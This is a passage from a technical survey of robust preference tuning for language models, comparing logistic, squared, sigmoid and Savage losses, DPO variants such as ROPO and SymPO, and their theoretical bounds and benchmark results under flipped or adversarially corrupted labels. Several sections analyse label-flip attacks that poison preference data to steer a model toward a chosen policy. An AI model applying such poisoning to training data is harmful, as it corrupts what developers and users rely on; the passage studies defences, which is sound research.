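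Removing the flagged comparisons improved the win rate of every method tested. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data both beat Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data. A developer who can train twice may therefore do better to filter the data with the redescending loss and then train with ordinary DPO. The improvement doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong, since removing close or confusing comparisons could also help.

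### Correct labels that the model contradicts

A redescending loss depends only on the margin, so it treats a correct label at −5 exactly like a wrong one. Suppose the longer response is better in 98 of 100 comparisons, and in the other two it contains a dangerous mistake. A model that has learned to prefer length might have a margin of +5 on the 98 and −5 on the two exceptions. These are the total pulls:

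| Loss | 98 ordinary comparisons | 2 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.66 | 1.99 |
| Sigmoid | 0.65 | 0.013 |

Under the logistic loss, the two exceptions pull harder on the model than all the other comparisons together, so training strongly pushes it to learn what distinguishes them. Under the sigmoid loss, they have almost no effect. The sigmoid loss would be the better choice if the two labels were mistakes, but we can't tell from the margins whether they were.

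Even a perfect reward model could not always identify flipped labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider a developer who knows the true margin of a comparison and must decide from one label whether it was flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rule is wrong 38% of the time at a true margin of 0.5, 12% at a margin of 2 and 0.7% at a margin of 5. Reliably identifying every flip in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would require all the true margins to exceed about 9.

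Flips are usually rarer than that, so an unlikely label is more likely to be an honest minority vote. With a flip rate of 10%, a label is more likely to be a flip than an honest vote only if the true model gives it a probability below 10%, or a margin below −2.2. A loss that already pulls weakly at a margin of −2 will therefore discard many honest votes along with the flips.

Fujisawa and colleagues inspected some of the comparisons that Hölder-DPO removed from Anthropic HH. Many contained harmful requests that a model should refuse, but both responses provided the information anyway, and annotators had ranked such pairs inconsistently. These labels may be useless for training, but they come from a small and important class of prompts, and removing them also removes much of the dataset's information about that class.

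Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of robustness treats the majority opinion as the target and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for tasks such as reducing toxicity but potentially harmful for dialogue about contested opinions, where they recommend methods that account for underrepresented groups.

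## Strong convexity against Lipschitz continuity

The influence formula divides the gradient from a wrong comparison by the curvature of the loss on the clean data. A developer who expects wrong labels therefore wants a small gradient and high curvature. A Lipschitz loss limits the gradient because its slope never exceeds a fixed constant. A strongly convex loss guarantees curvature, but no loss can be both Lipschitz and strongly convex at every margin.

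### Why no loss has both properties

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. If the curvature is at least m everywhere, the slope rises by at least m(b − a) between a margin a and a larger margin b. If the slope also stays between −L and L, it can't rise by more than 2L. Together these give

b − a ≤ 2L/m.

So a loss can be both m-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz only on an interval of margins no longer than 2L/m. Since the real line is unbounded, no function can have both properties on all of it.

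On a limited range the two can coexist, at a price. If margins stay between −M and M, the range has length 2M, so the largest slope divided by the smallest curvature is at least M for any loss. The ratio is 1 + M for the squared loss and 1 + e^M for the logistic loss:

| Range of margins | Lowest possible ratio | Squared | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| −4 to 4 | 4 | 5 | 56 |
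| −10 to 10 | 10 | 11 | 22,000 |

The squared loss comes close to the best possible ratio on wide ranges of margins. The slope of the logistic loss changes mostly near a margin of zero, so the loss has little curvature elsewhere. This comparison somewhat overstates the squared loss's advantage because the two losses use different scales. The squared loss is lowest at a margin of 1, whereas a logistic margin is a log-odds and can easily reach 5 for a clear preference.

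### Push divided by curvature

Let F be the average loss on clean data and G the average loss after some labels have gone wrong. Call the difference between their gradients the push. At the minimum of G, the gradient of G is zero, so the gradient of F there is as large as the push. At the minimum of F, the gradient of F is zero. If F has a curvature of at least μ in every direction, its gradient must change by at least μ times the distance between the two minima. Therefore

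distance between the minima ≤ push / μ.

The influence formula is an approximation for small amounts of contamination. This bound holds for any amount, provided that μ is positive everywhere between the two minima.

Now take a linear model that gives a comparison the score s, a weighted sum of feature differences. Reversing the label changes the loss from ℓ(s) to ℓ(−s). For the logistic loss the change is

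log(1 + e^s) − log(1 + e^(−s)) = s,

and for the squared loss it is (1 + s)² − (1 − s)² = 4s. Both are straight lines, so a flip shifts the slope by the same amount at every margin, 1 for the logistic loss and 4 for the squared loss. The curvature stays as it was.

| Loss | Shift in slope | Curvature at margin 0 | Curvature at margin 4 | Shift ÷ curvature at 0 | Shift ÷ curvature at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
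| Logistic | 1 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 4 | 57 |
| Squared | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same property for DPO with a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If v is the difference between the two responses' features, reversing the label shifts the gradient by βv, whatever the current weights are.

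The one-weight model from the previous section shows the difference between the losses. Suppose 99% of labels, instead of 90%, favour the response with more of the feature. If another 1% of labels flip, the logistic weight falls from log 99 = 4.60 to log 49 = 3.89. The bound on this fall is 1.01. With a 60% majority, the same number of flips lowers the logistic weight by only 0.04. The squared-loss weight falls by 0.02 in both cases, which is exactly its bound.

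The fall of 0.70 in log-odds lowers the modelled probability by only one percentage point under either loss, from 99% to 98%. It still matters for the trained model, because in DPO the margin also determines how far the policy moves from the reference.

### Random flips shrink the least-squares solution

The squared loss is convex and not Lipschitz, and one might expect random flips to ruin it. With linear scores they don't. Let v be the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, and let m be the average of v. The average squared loss is

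average of (1 − w·v)² = 1 − 2w·m + average of (w·v)².

Reversing a label changes the sign of v but doesn't change (w·v)². Flips at rate ε therefore change only the middle term, replacing m with (1 − 2ε)m. With the last term fixed, the best weights are proportional to m, so the flips multiply every weight by 1 − 2ε. The direction of the weight vector stays the same, and so does the ranking of any two responses.

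Manwani and Sastry proved that least squares tolerates uniform noise in this way, but that tolerance doesn't make the ranking correct. Least squares already fails on Long and Servedio's four comparisons with clean labels, and flipping 10% of the labels only scales the weights from (1.03, 11.0) to (0.82, 8.8).

Under both the squared and the logistic loss, flipped labels act as a penalty on confident scores. The squared loss behaves better here because its penalty is quadratic in the score. The clean risk already contains the same quadratic term, so increasing it shrinks the solution without changing its direction. The logistic penalty grows roughly in proportion to the absolute score, and it can change the solution's direction because the clean risk has no term of that shape.

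Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, study a benefit of this penalty on separable data, where the logistic loss has no minimum without it. Their upper bound on the clean loss of the trained linear model is lowest when the flip rate is on the order of √(d log n / n), for n examples with d features. With 10 features and 10,000 examples, that is about 10%, ignoring constants. They warn that this is a worst-case bound and that a lower flip rate, or none, may do better on a given problem.

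In language models, the squared loss has not shown much tolerance to label noise. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) flipped 40% of the labels in the film-review task that Fujisawa and colleagues later used. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.90 for SLiC's hinge loss, 0.88 for DPO and 0.82 for IPO, which uses the squared loss. DPO with clean labels reached 0.99. IPO was ahead of DPO at only one of the five checkpoints. One possible reason is that flipping labels at rate ε multiplies IPO's best margins by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 40%, they are a fifth of their clean size, so the policy moves in the right direction but not very far. The experiment also used a non-linear model and finite data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

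### Five extreme comparisons

Least squares loses its good behaviour when a few comparisons have much larger feature differences than the rest. Suppose that in 95 comparisons the better response is more accurate by 1. It is also longer by 1 in 60 of them and shorter by 1 in the other 35. The least-squares weights are exactly 1 for accuracy and 0 for length, and they rank all 95 correctly. Now add five comparisons in which the responses are equally long but differ in accuracy by 20:

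| Labels of the five | Squared: weights (accuracy, length) | Squared: errors in 100 | Logistic: errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0.09, 0.24) | 35 | 0 |
| Reversed | (−0.006, 0.26) | 40 | 40 |

Every label in the first row is correct, but the model trained with squared loss still misranks all 35 comparisons in which the winner is shorter. An accuracy weight of 1 would give the five extreme comparisons a margin of 20 and a loss of 361 each, so training lowers the weight to 0.09. The model then relies mainly on length, which agrees with the label in most of the ordinary comparisons. Random label flips across the whole dataset would shrink both weights without changing the 35 errors.

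The second row shows that a Lipschitz loss isn't safe either. The Lipschitz constant limits the slope with respect to the margin, but the gradient for a weight is that slope times the feature difference. A comparison with a difference of 20 can therefore have 20 times the effect of one with a difference of 1. At zero weights, the five reversed comparisons together pull the accuracy weight down by 100 times the slope, while the other 95 pull it up by 95 times the slope.

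A guarantee for a Lipschitz loss also needs a limit on the features. Theoretical papers usually assume that each response's feature vector has a norm of at most 1. In a language model, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses can produce large differences in log-probability.

### Curvature constants for DPO

Theorists who study DPO need a positive curvature, and they get one by limiting the margins. With a log-linear policy and margins no larger than M in size, the curvature of the average DPO loss in the weights is at least

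μ = β² · σ(M)(1 − σ(M)) · s,

where s is the average squared feature difference in the direction where it is smallest. The second factor is the logistic curvature at the most extreme margin allowed. The third is a condition on the data: if no comparison varies a certain combination of features, the loss is flat in that direction.

Three papers use versions of this constant. Chowdhury and colleagues write the middle factor as 1/(2 + e^(−4βα₀) + e^(4βα₀)), where α₀ bounds the unnormalised score of any response. This equals σ(M)(1 − σ(M)) at M = 4βα₀. The 4 arises because a margin involves two responses, each scored by two policies. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) studies preferences that shift between training and deployment. It uses β² times the same factor at M = 4βB, where B bounds the length of the weight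 vector, and requires s to be positive for every distribution of comparisons in the set it guards against. Yang and colleagues bound the distance between the weights and the reference weights instead of the length of the weight vector.

The middle factor is 0.018 at M = 4 and 0.000045 at M = 10. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error in the weights, for DPO with a correction for random flips, is proportional to

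1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where γ is the middle factor, d the number of weights and n the number of comparisons. A flip rate of 40% multiplies the bound by 5. At a fixed β, allowing margins of 10 instead of 4 multiplies it by about 390, even if no label is wrong. The constant is pessimistic because it treats every comparison as if it had the most extreme margin. If most margins are moderate, the true average curvature is much higher.

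### The gap between two training runs

The displacement bound compares two minima, but developers usually stop training before reaching one. Yang and colleagues prove a version that holds at every step. They compare two runs of gradient descent from the same starting weights, one on the clean data and one on the attacked data. With a small enough step size η, each step does two things to the gap between the runs. Curvature multiplies the gap by at most 1 − ημ, and the wrong labels add at most η times the push. After T steps, these contributions add up to

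gap ≤ (push/μ) · (1 − (1 − ημ)^T) ≤ push/μ.

In their theorem, the push also includes the bias from their defence, which discards the comparisons that could do the most damage if reversed. The divergence of one policy from the other is then at most half the squared gap.

The proof requires a positive μ, which the unrestricted DPO loss lacks because its curvature approaches zero as margins grow. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that training stays within a fixed distance R of the reference weights. They show that some such assumption is necessary. On a completely flat loss, the clean run does not move, but a constant push moves the attacked run by the same amount at every step, so the gap between them grows in proportion to T.

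A rough calculation suggests that the numerical guarantee is weak. The main experiments use 384 features and β = 1. Each response's feature vector has length at most 1, so the difference between two has length at most 2. Suppose 1% of the labels flip, every feature difference has length 2, and R is 2, which keeps every margin within 4. The push can then be 0.02. The average squared length of the differences is 4, spread over 384 directions, so s is at most about 0.01 and μ at most 0.00018. The bound on the gap is therefore at least 109. But two runs that both stay within 2 of the reference can't be more than 4 apart, so the bound adds no information in this case. The theorem is useful for identifying what stability depends on, but not for estimating the size of the gap.

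### Extra curvature from a quadratic penalty

Adding the penalty (λ/2)·‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the reference weight vector, raises the curvature by λ in every direction. It also pulls the weights towards the reference with a force of up to λR. Yang and colleagues measure the distance from the clean solution without a penalty, so their bound becomes

gap ≤ (push + λR)/(μ + λ).

This is a weighted average of push/μ and R, with weights μ and λ. The penalty therefore improves the bound only if push/μ is larger than R. In that case, the bound falls toward R as λ grows, but never below it, and the limit is a policy that never leaves the reference. A developer therefore can't use the formula to choose a moderate penalty.

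The one-weight model with a 99% majority illustrates the trade-off:

| Penalty λ | Weight at 99% | Weight at 98% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 3.89 | −0.70 |
| 0.01 | 3.14 | 2.95 | −0.19 |

The penalty cuts the effect of the flips by almost three quarters, but it lowers the clean weight by 1.45, twice as much as the flips changed the weight without the penalty. The penalty is therefore worth using only if the developer cares more about stability than about matching the clean solution.

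Yang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the largest feature differences in 30% of the SHP data, both versions of their defence stayed closer to the clean policy without a penalty than with one. The penalty helped against an attack designed to steer the model to a chosen policy. Across three datasets, the penalised versions beat plain DPO when 20 to 30% of labels were reversed, but at lower rates the bias could outweigh the benefit.

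### Corruption bounds for log and square losses

Other theorists ask how much reward a policy loses when a share of the labels is arbitrary. In the Huber model of corruption, each label comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − α and from an unknown bad distribution with probability α. The bad distribution can differ between comparisons, so the model covers much more than random flips.

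*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for a variant of DPO with an extra penalty for straying from the reference. It replaces the log loss, −log p, with the square loss (1 − p)², where p = σ(z) is the modelled probability of the label. This loss never exceeds 1, unlike IPO's squared loss, which applies to the margin and is unbounded. It is the Savage loss, which forecasters call the Brier score, so the guarantee applies to a bounded, non-convex loss. Tang and colleagues had already used it, although Zhou, Wu and colleagues describe their method as the first in alignment to do so.

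Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, tightened the analysis of the same algorithm. These are the guaranteed limits on the lost reward, leaving out constants and a factor κ that all of them share:

| Loss | Kind of wrong label | Limit on the lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| Square, 2025 analysis | arbitrary, share α | √(log N / n) + √α |
| Square, 2026 analysis | arbitrary, share α | √(log N / n) + α |
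| Log | random flips at a known rate ε | √(log N / n) / (1 − 2ε) |
| Log | arbitrary, share α | none proved |

N is the number of policies the method chooses from, and n is the number of comparisons. The corruption term remains even as more data makes the first term vanish. At α = 1%, the new analysis lowers the corruption term from 0.1 to 0.01.

No method can guarantee an error below a term proportional to α, the fraction of corrupted labels. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A, but a tenth of the labels come from someone who always votes for B. Then 63% of the labels favor A, and even with unlimited data, no method can tell this apart from uncorrupted labels in a population where 63% prefer A.

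For the log loss, Weng and colleagues put the known flip rate into the model's predicted probabilities and obtain the same rate as for the square loss. They leave arbitrary corruption open, explaining that the log loss is unbounded. This gap is not evidence that the log loss does worse. Their algorithm clips the margins, and the log loss is bounded on the clipped range. Both losses are proper, so with unlimited data and a model that can fit each comparison separately, both would return 63% in the example.

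The shared factor κ limits the practical value of these results. It is at least e^(2R), where R is now the range of the true rewards. At R = 3 this is about 400, while a policy can lose at most 3 in reward. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would exceed this maximum, and so be uninformative, once more than 0.7% of labels were corrupted. At R = 1 the threshold would be about 14%. The factor is also close to the inverse of the logistic curvature at a margin of 2R, so low curvature at large margins weakens these bounds too, even though the loss is bounded. The bounds also assume that the set of policies contains the best one, which excludes the restricted models in Long and Servedio's theorem.

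When labels are both randomly flipped and corrupted by an attacker, the order matters. An attacker who acts before the random flips adds a term of α, while one who acts after them adds α/(1 − 2ε), or 2.5α at a flip rate of 30%. The second term is larger because the correction for random flips magnifies the observed labels, including those the attacker changed. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) reports the same ordering for linear models, where both RLHF and DPO reduce to logistic regression.

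A developer can also limit the influence of corrupted examples through the training algorithm, without changing the loss. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) do this in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* by filtering out the most unusual gradients at each step. Their method requires a limit on the variance of the gradients, but not a Lipschitz constant for individual examples. The unavoidable error is proportional to the square root of the corrupted share, because examples can be more extreme than a yes-or-no label. For example, if 1% of examples have a value of 10 and the rest are zero, the variance is about 1 and the mean shifts by 0.1, the square root of 0.01.

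### The position of bounded losses

The sigmoid and Savage losses are Lipschitz, with slopes no steeper than 0.25 and 0.30. They pay for their ceilings with negative curvature at some margins:

| Loss | Shift from a flip at margin 0 | Shift at margin 4 | Curvature at −4 | Curvature at 0 | Curvature at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Savage | 0.5 | 0.035 | −0.033 | 0.125 | 0.0012 |
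| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.035 | −0.017 | 0 | 0.017 |

Flipping the label of a clear comparison changes the slope of either bounded loss by only 0.035, compared with 1 for the logistic loss. But the displacement bound requires positive curvature everywhere between the clean and corrupted minima. Near a good solution most comparisons have positive margins, so the average curvature may well be positive there and the bound can hold locally, though it does not rule out a second minimum elsewhere.

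The dataset with five reversed extreme comparisons has such a second solution. Under the sigmoid loss, weights of (10, 0) make no errors and have a total loss of 5, one for each reversed label. Weights that rely on length have a loss of at least 35. The correct ranking therefore has the lowest sigmoid loss, but minimizing the squared or logistic loss doesn't produce it. Gradient descent on the sigmoid loss doesn't reach it from zero weights either. The first step makes the accuracy weight negative, it stays negative, and the run ends with the same 40 errors as the logistic loss.

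A quadratic penalty can restore convexity here too. The curvature of the sigmoid loss is never below −0.096, so with feature differences of length 1 or less, any λ above 0.096 makes the penalised loss strongly convex. But in the one-weight model, a penalty of that size keeps the weight near 1.5 even if every label is correct, so the model never gives the better response a probability above about 82%.

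## Bounded losses in preference tuning: ROPO and SymPO

ROPO and SymPO apply the sigmoid loss to language models. ROPO mixes it with DPO's logistic loss and adds two steps that clean the data. SymPO uses the sigmoid or ramp loss alone. Both methods outperformed DPO on randomly flipped labels in their designers' tests, but other differences from DPO probably explain part of the improvement.

### ROPO's mixed loss

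In *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) multiplied DPO's gradient weight, σ(−z), by σ(z), the probability that the model gives to the label. The product is largest at a margin of zero and falls equally on both sides. It is also the size of the sigmoid loss's slope, so their choice of gradient weight led to a symmetric loss.

A loss this cautious might learn too little from clean data, so ROPO keeps some of the logistic loss:

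ℓ = 4α/(1 + α)² · log(1 + e^(−z)) + 4α²/(1 + α)² · 1/(1 + e^z).

The sigmoid part has α times the weight of the logistic part, and the scaling makes the largest possible pull exactly 1. At the default α = 14, the weights are 0.25 and 3.48. Liang and colleagues also want the logistic part because it gives softer preference probabilities, which might keep a model from disregarding minorities. With unlimited data and a separate margin for each comparison, these are the probabilities that each loss assigns to the majority's choice:

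| Share of labels for the majority's choice | Logistic | ROPO, α = 14 | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 79% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

The mixture is much closer to the sigmoid loss than to the logistic loss, but label flips still affect it. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the probability that ROPO assigns to a 70% majority preference from 95% to 91%.

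### The reach of the noise-tolerance theorem

The theorem covers only the sigmoid part of the loss and gives no guarantee for the full loss. For any flip rate below one half, including zero, the minimiser of that part gives the majority's choice a probability of 1, as the symmetry argument implies.

Long and Servedio's four comparisons show that the difference can matter. At g = 0.01 and a flip rate of 10%, the sigmoid loss favours a linear model that ranks all four correctly. ROPO's mixture at α = 14 is lowest at weights of about (6.3, 37), which rank both copies of the second comparison wrongly, because even its small logistic part penalises large weights too heavily.

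Liang and colleagues also claim that the sigmoid loss separates mislabelled comparisons from correct ones more easily. They compare how close a model must be to each loss's minimiser before a wrong label is sure to have a higher loss than a correct one. With 70% majorities and a 20% flip rate, the model must be within 12 percentage points of the minimiser for the logistic loss and within 50 for the sigmoid loss. But in this example both conditions are equivalent, because each requires the model to give the majority's choice in each comparison a probability above 50%. The sigmoid loss allows more error only because its minimiser is further above 50%.

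The logistic, sigmoid and mixed losses all fall as the margin rises, so for a given model all three rank the comparisons in the same order. Any advantage one loss has in finding wrong labels must come from the model trained with it.

### Filtering and rejection sampling

ROPO alternates between training and cleaning:

1. Train the policy on the current data with the mixed loss.
2. Remove the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss.
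3. For each removed prompt, sample three new responses from the policy.
4. Pair each new response with each of the two original ones, and label the original as better.
5. Add the pair with the lowest loss to the data, and train again.

The filtering rule minimises the total weighted loss when each comparison has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights must add up to a fixed number. It gives the comparisons with the smallest losses a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

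Steps 3 to 5 use rejection sampling because filtering can remove a useful prompt along with its wrong label. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination. However, no annotator provides the new labels, so this step adds another wrong label if the policy's own response is better than the original. Choosing the pair with the lowest loss also favours pairs that the model already ranks as labelled, and training on these changes the model least.

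In one test with flipped labels, Liang and colleagues looked at the fifth of the training data with the highest loss. Under ROPO, 60% of these comparisons had flipped labels, against about 34% under DPO. ROPO's filter therefore catches many more flipped labels than a filter based on DPO's loss would, but 40% of the comparisons it removes have labels that were not flipped.

### ROPO's results

Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets and flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the labels. For each method they chose β and the learning rate on the data without added flips. GPT-4 judged the outputs, against the answers of an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summaries for TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts. These are some of the win rates, in per cent:

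| Model and dataset | Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| | ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| | ROPO | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | DPO | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| | ROPO | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | DPO | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |
| | ROPO | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

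The flips hardly affected ROPO's performance. On TL;DR, ROPO also led DPO by 16 to 22 points with no labels flipped. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset already contains many wrong labels. The lead could also come from ROPO's rejection sampling, which adds new comparisons that DPO lacked and that may help on any data.

The number of passes over the data also matters. With 20% of the labels flipped on TL;DR, Mistral-7B rose from 68.8% after one epoch of ROPO to 77.8% after three, while with DPO it fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. The gap was 12 points after one epoch. It is 21 points in the table above because the table compares ROPO's score after three epochs with DPO's score after one.

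Only one experiment separates the loss from the cleaning steps, with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

| Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filtering and rejection sampling | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the loss added 3.7 points to the win rate and filtering added 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without flipped labels, the loss scored 1.4 points below DPO, but that DPO score comes from an already published model, whose training may have differed in other ways. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about one point. The 3.7-point gain is therefore fairly convincing, but most of the smaller differences are not.

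Lower values of α worked better for dialogue and higher values for summarisation. Liang and colleagues say that quality is more objective in summarisation and that wrong labels do more harm there. In the version published in 2025, they add four noise settings that they describe as practical and report that ROPO's lead grows with the noise rate.

### Swapping the two responses

SymPO (Symmetric Preference Optimization) drops the logistic part and minimises a symmetric loss of DPO's margin (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*). The guarantee for such losses requires every label to flip with the same probability. This condition fails if annotators are sensitive to the order of the responses.

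To remove this asymmetry, Nishimori and colleagues imagine swapping the two responses and reversing the label in a random half of the comparisons. This doesn't change the loss, but it makes each response equally likely to be the better one and replaces the two flip rates with their average. For example, if the better response comes first in half the data, and annotators err on 5% of those comparisons and 45% of the rest, the combined flip rate is 25%.

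This works if the original order was arbitrary. Suppose instead that system A's answers always came first, and that A's answer is better in 40 of 100 comparisons. With the same error rates, A's answer is labelled as better in 38 of those 40 comparisons and in 27 of the other 60, for a total of 65, although B's answer is better in 60. A model that can distinguish answers only by which system wrote them would learn to rank A's answers higher under any calibrated loss.

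The average flip rate in this example is 29%, and both separate rates are below one half, as the proof requires. The proof fails because it uses a flip rate averaged over the whole dataset, while the guarantee for symmetric losses requires every comparison to have the same flip rate. Swapping the responses after annotation, rather than before, cannot fix this.

### Why the order of rewards is enough

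A symmetric loss gives only the order of the rewards. Nishimori and colleagues prove that this is enough to improve on the reference policy. Their proof starts from the best policy for a learned reward r, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the rescaled multiplier. If r puts the responses in the right order, better responses get larger multipliers, so the covariance is positive unless all responses are equally good.

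An example with three responses shows how little the result promises. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy chooses each a third of the time, and β is 1. The last column subtracts the penalty for leaving the reference policy:

| Learned rewards | Average true reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 2 (correct) | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 0, 5, 5.1 | 1.52 | 1.13 |
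| 0, 0.1, 5 | 1.98 | 0.96 |

All three learned rewards rank the responses correctly and raise the average true reward. But the last one moves the policy so far that it scores below the reference policy on the objective RLHF is meant to maximise. With unlimited training under the sigmoid loss, the policy would eventually give only the best response and score 0.90 after the penalty.

The proof also assumes that:

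- the more popular response in each pair has the higher true reward,
- the data cover all pairs of responses,
- the model can represent the best reward,
- the data are unlimited.

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge the last limitation, and also that real annotators err more often when two responses are similar.

### What the logistic loss can get wrong

Minimizing the logistic loss also identifies the better response despite random label flips if the model can score every comparison separately. Reward models and DPO can't score comparisons separately, because each margin has to be a difference between two rewards.

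Clean Bradley-Terry labels fit this form exactly. If B's reward is 2 higher than A's, and C's is 2 higher than B's, then C's is 4 higher than A's, and the log-odds of the labels add up the same way. With flipped labels, they no longer do. At a flip rate of 20%, a log-odds of 2 shrinks to 0.99, but a log-odds of 4 shrinks to 1.32 instead of the 1.97 that addition would require. No set of rewards fits these numbers, so the rewards that minimize the logistic loss are a compromise that depends on which comparisons are common.

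Take four responses A, B, C and D with true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 5, and flip 20% of the labels:

| Comparison | Share of data | True difference | Log-odds after flips | Difference fitted by logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 32% | 2 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| C over B | 32% | 2 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| D over A | 32% | 5 | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| D over C | 4% | 1 | 0.57 | −0.22 |

The logistic loss ranks C above D, and more data of the same kind would not change this. Label flips shrink the one large reward gap between A and D more than the two moderate gaps that separate A from C. A symmetric loss does not require trading off one pair against another, because rewards in the correct order can match the majority preference for all four pairs.

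If all pairs are equally common, flipped labels do not change the ranking learned with the logistic loss. At the loss's minimum, each response's predicted win rate equals its observed win rate, and flips move the observed rates towards one half without changing their order. With unlimited data, a symmetric loss therefore helps only when comparisons are sampled unevenly or the model is too simple to fit them all.

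### SymPO's tests

Nishimori and colleagues first trained a small network on 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits. The true reward of an image is its digit, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so some favour the smaller digit even before any flips. If the digits are equally common, this is the case for about 9% of labels. These are the shares of test pairs in which the network ranked the larger digit higher:

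| Loss | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The bounded losses did clearly better, and overfitting is a likelier explanation than the theorem. Training used each pair 100 times. The logistic loss keeps pushing the network's output towards a wrong label until the network fits it, while the sigmoid and ramp losses push less when the output disagrees with the label. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it never stops pushing, and it did much worse than the two bounded losses. The theorem probably doesn't explain the result because random pairs of digits are about equally common, so the logistic loss would also learn the right order with enough data.

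The language model tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. For ROPO, Nishimori and colleagues used only the loss. These are the win rates, in per cent:

| Loss | HH, 0% flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, 0% flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
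| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 5.2 points. It led by 3.0 points without added flips, so better tolerance of the flips accounts for at most 2.2 points of the lead. On HH, its lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points, and the ramp loss had no advantage over DPO at 40% flips. rDPO and cDPO, which correct or soften DPO's loss for flips, did no better than DPO on UltraFeedback with flipped labels, even though they used the true flip rate.

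The scores average ten rounds of generating answers. These rounds show how much answers vary from sample to sample, but not how much the result would change with another training run or another set of flipped labels. The 2026 abstract makes a suitably modest claim that SymPO's results at high noise are "competitive or higher" compared with those of existing robust methods.

### One beta for every loss

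The lead without added flips could mean that the original datasets contain wrong labels. It could also come from the settings. All methods used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, and the same β has different effects under different losses:

| Loss | Pull at margin 0 | Margin where the pull is a tenth of that | Difference in log-ratios at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.50 | 2.9 | 29 |
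| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 3.6 | 36 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 1.00 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Ramp | 0.50 | 1 (pull drops to zero) | 10 |

At the start of training, the sigmoid loss has a gradient half as large as DPO's and a quarter as large as ROPO's. With plain gradient descent, this would be equivalent to a lower learning rate. Commonly used optimisers such as Adam largely cancel constant factors in the gradient, so the difference may matter little.

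The last column is harder to dismiss. The ramp loss stops changing the policy once the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 10, while the other losses keep changing it well beyond that. The contrast is even larger with Nishimori and colleagues' sample code for the ramp loss, which computes 1/2 − z instead of the 1/2 − z/2 in their formula and so stops changing the policy at a difference of 5.

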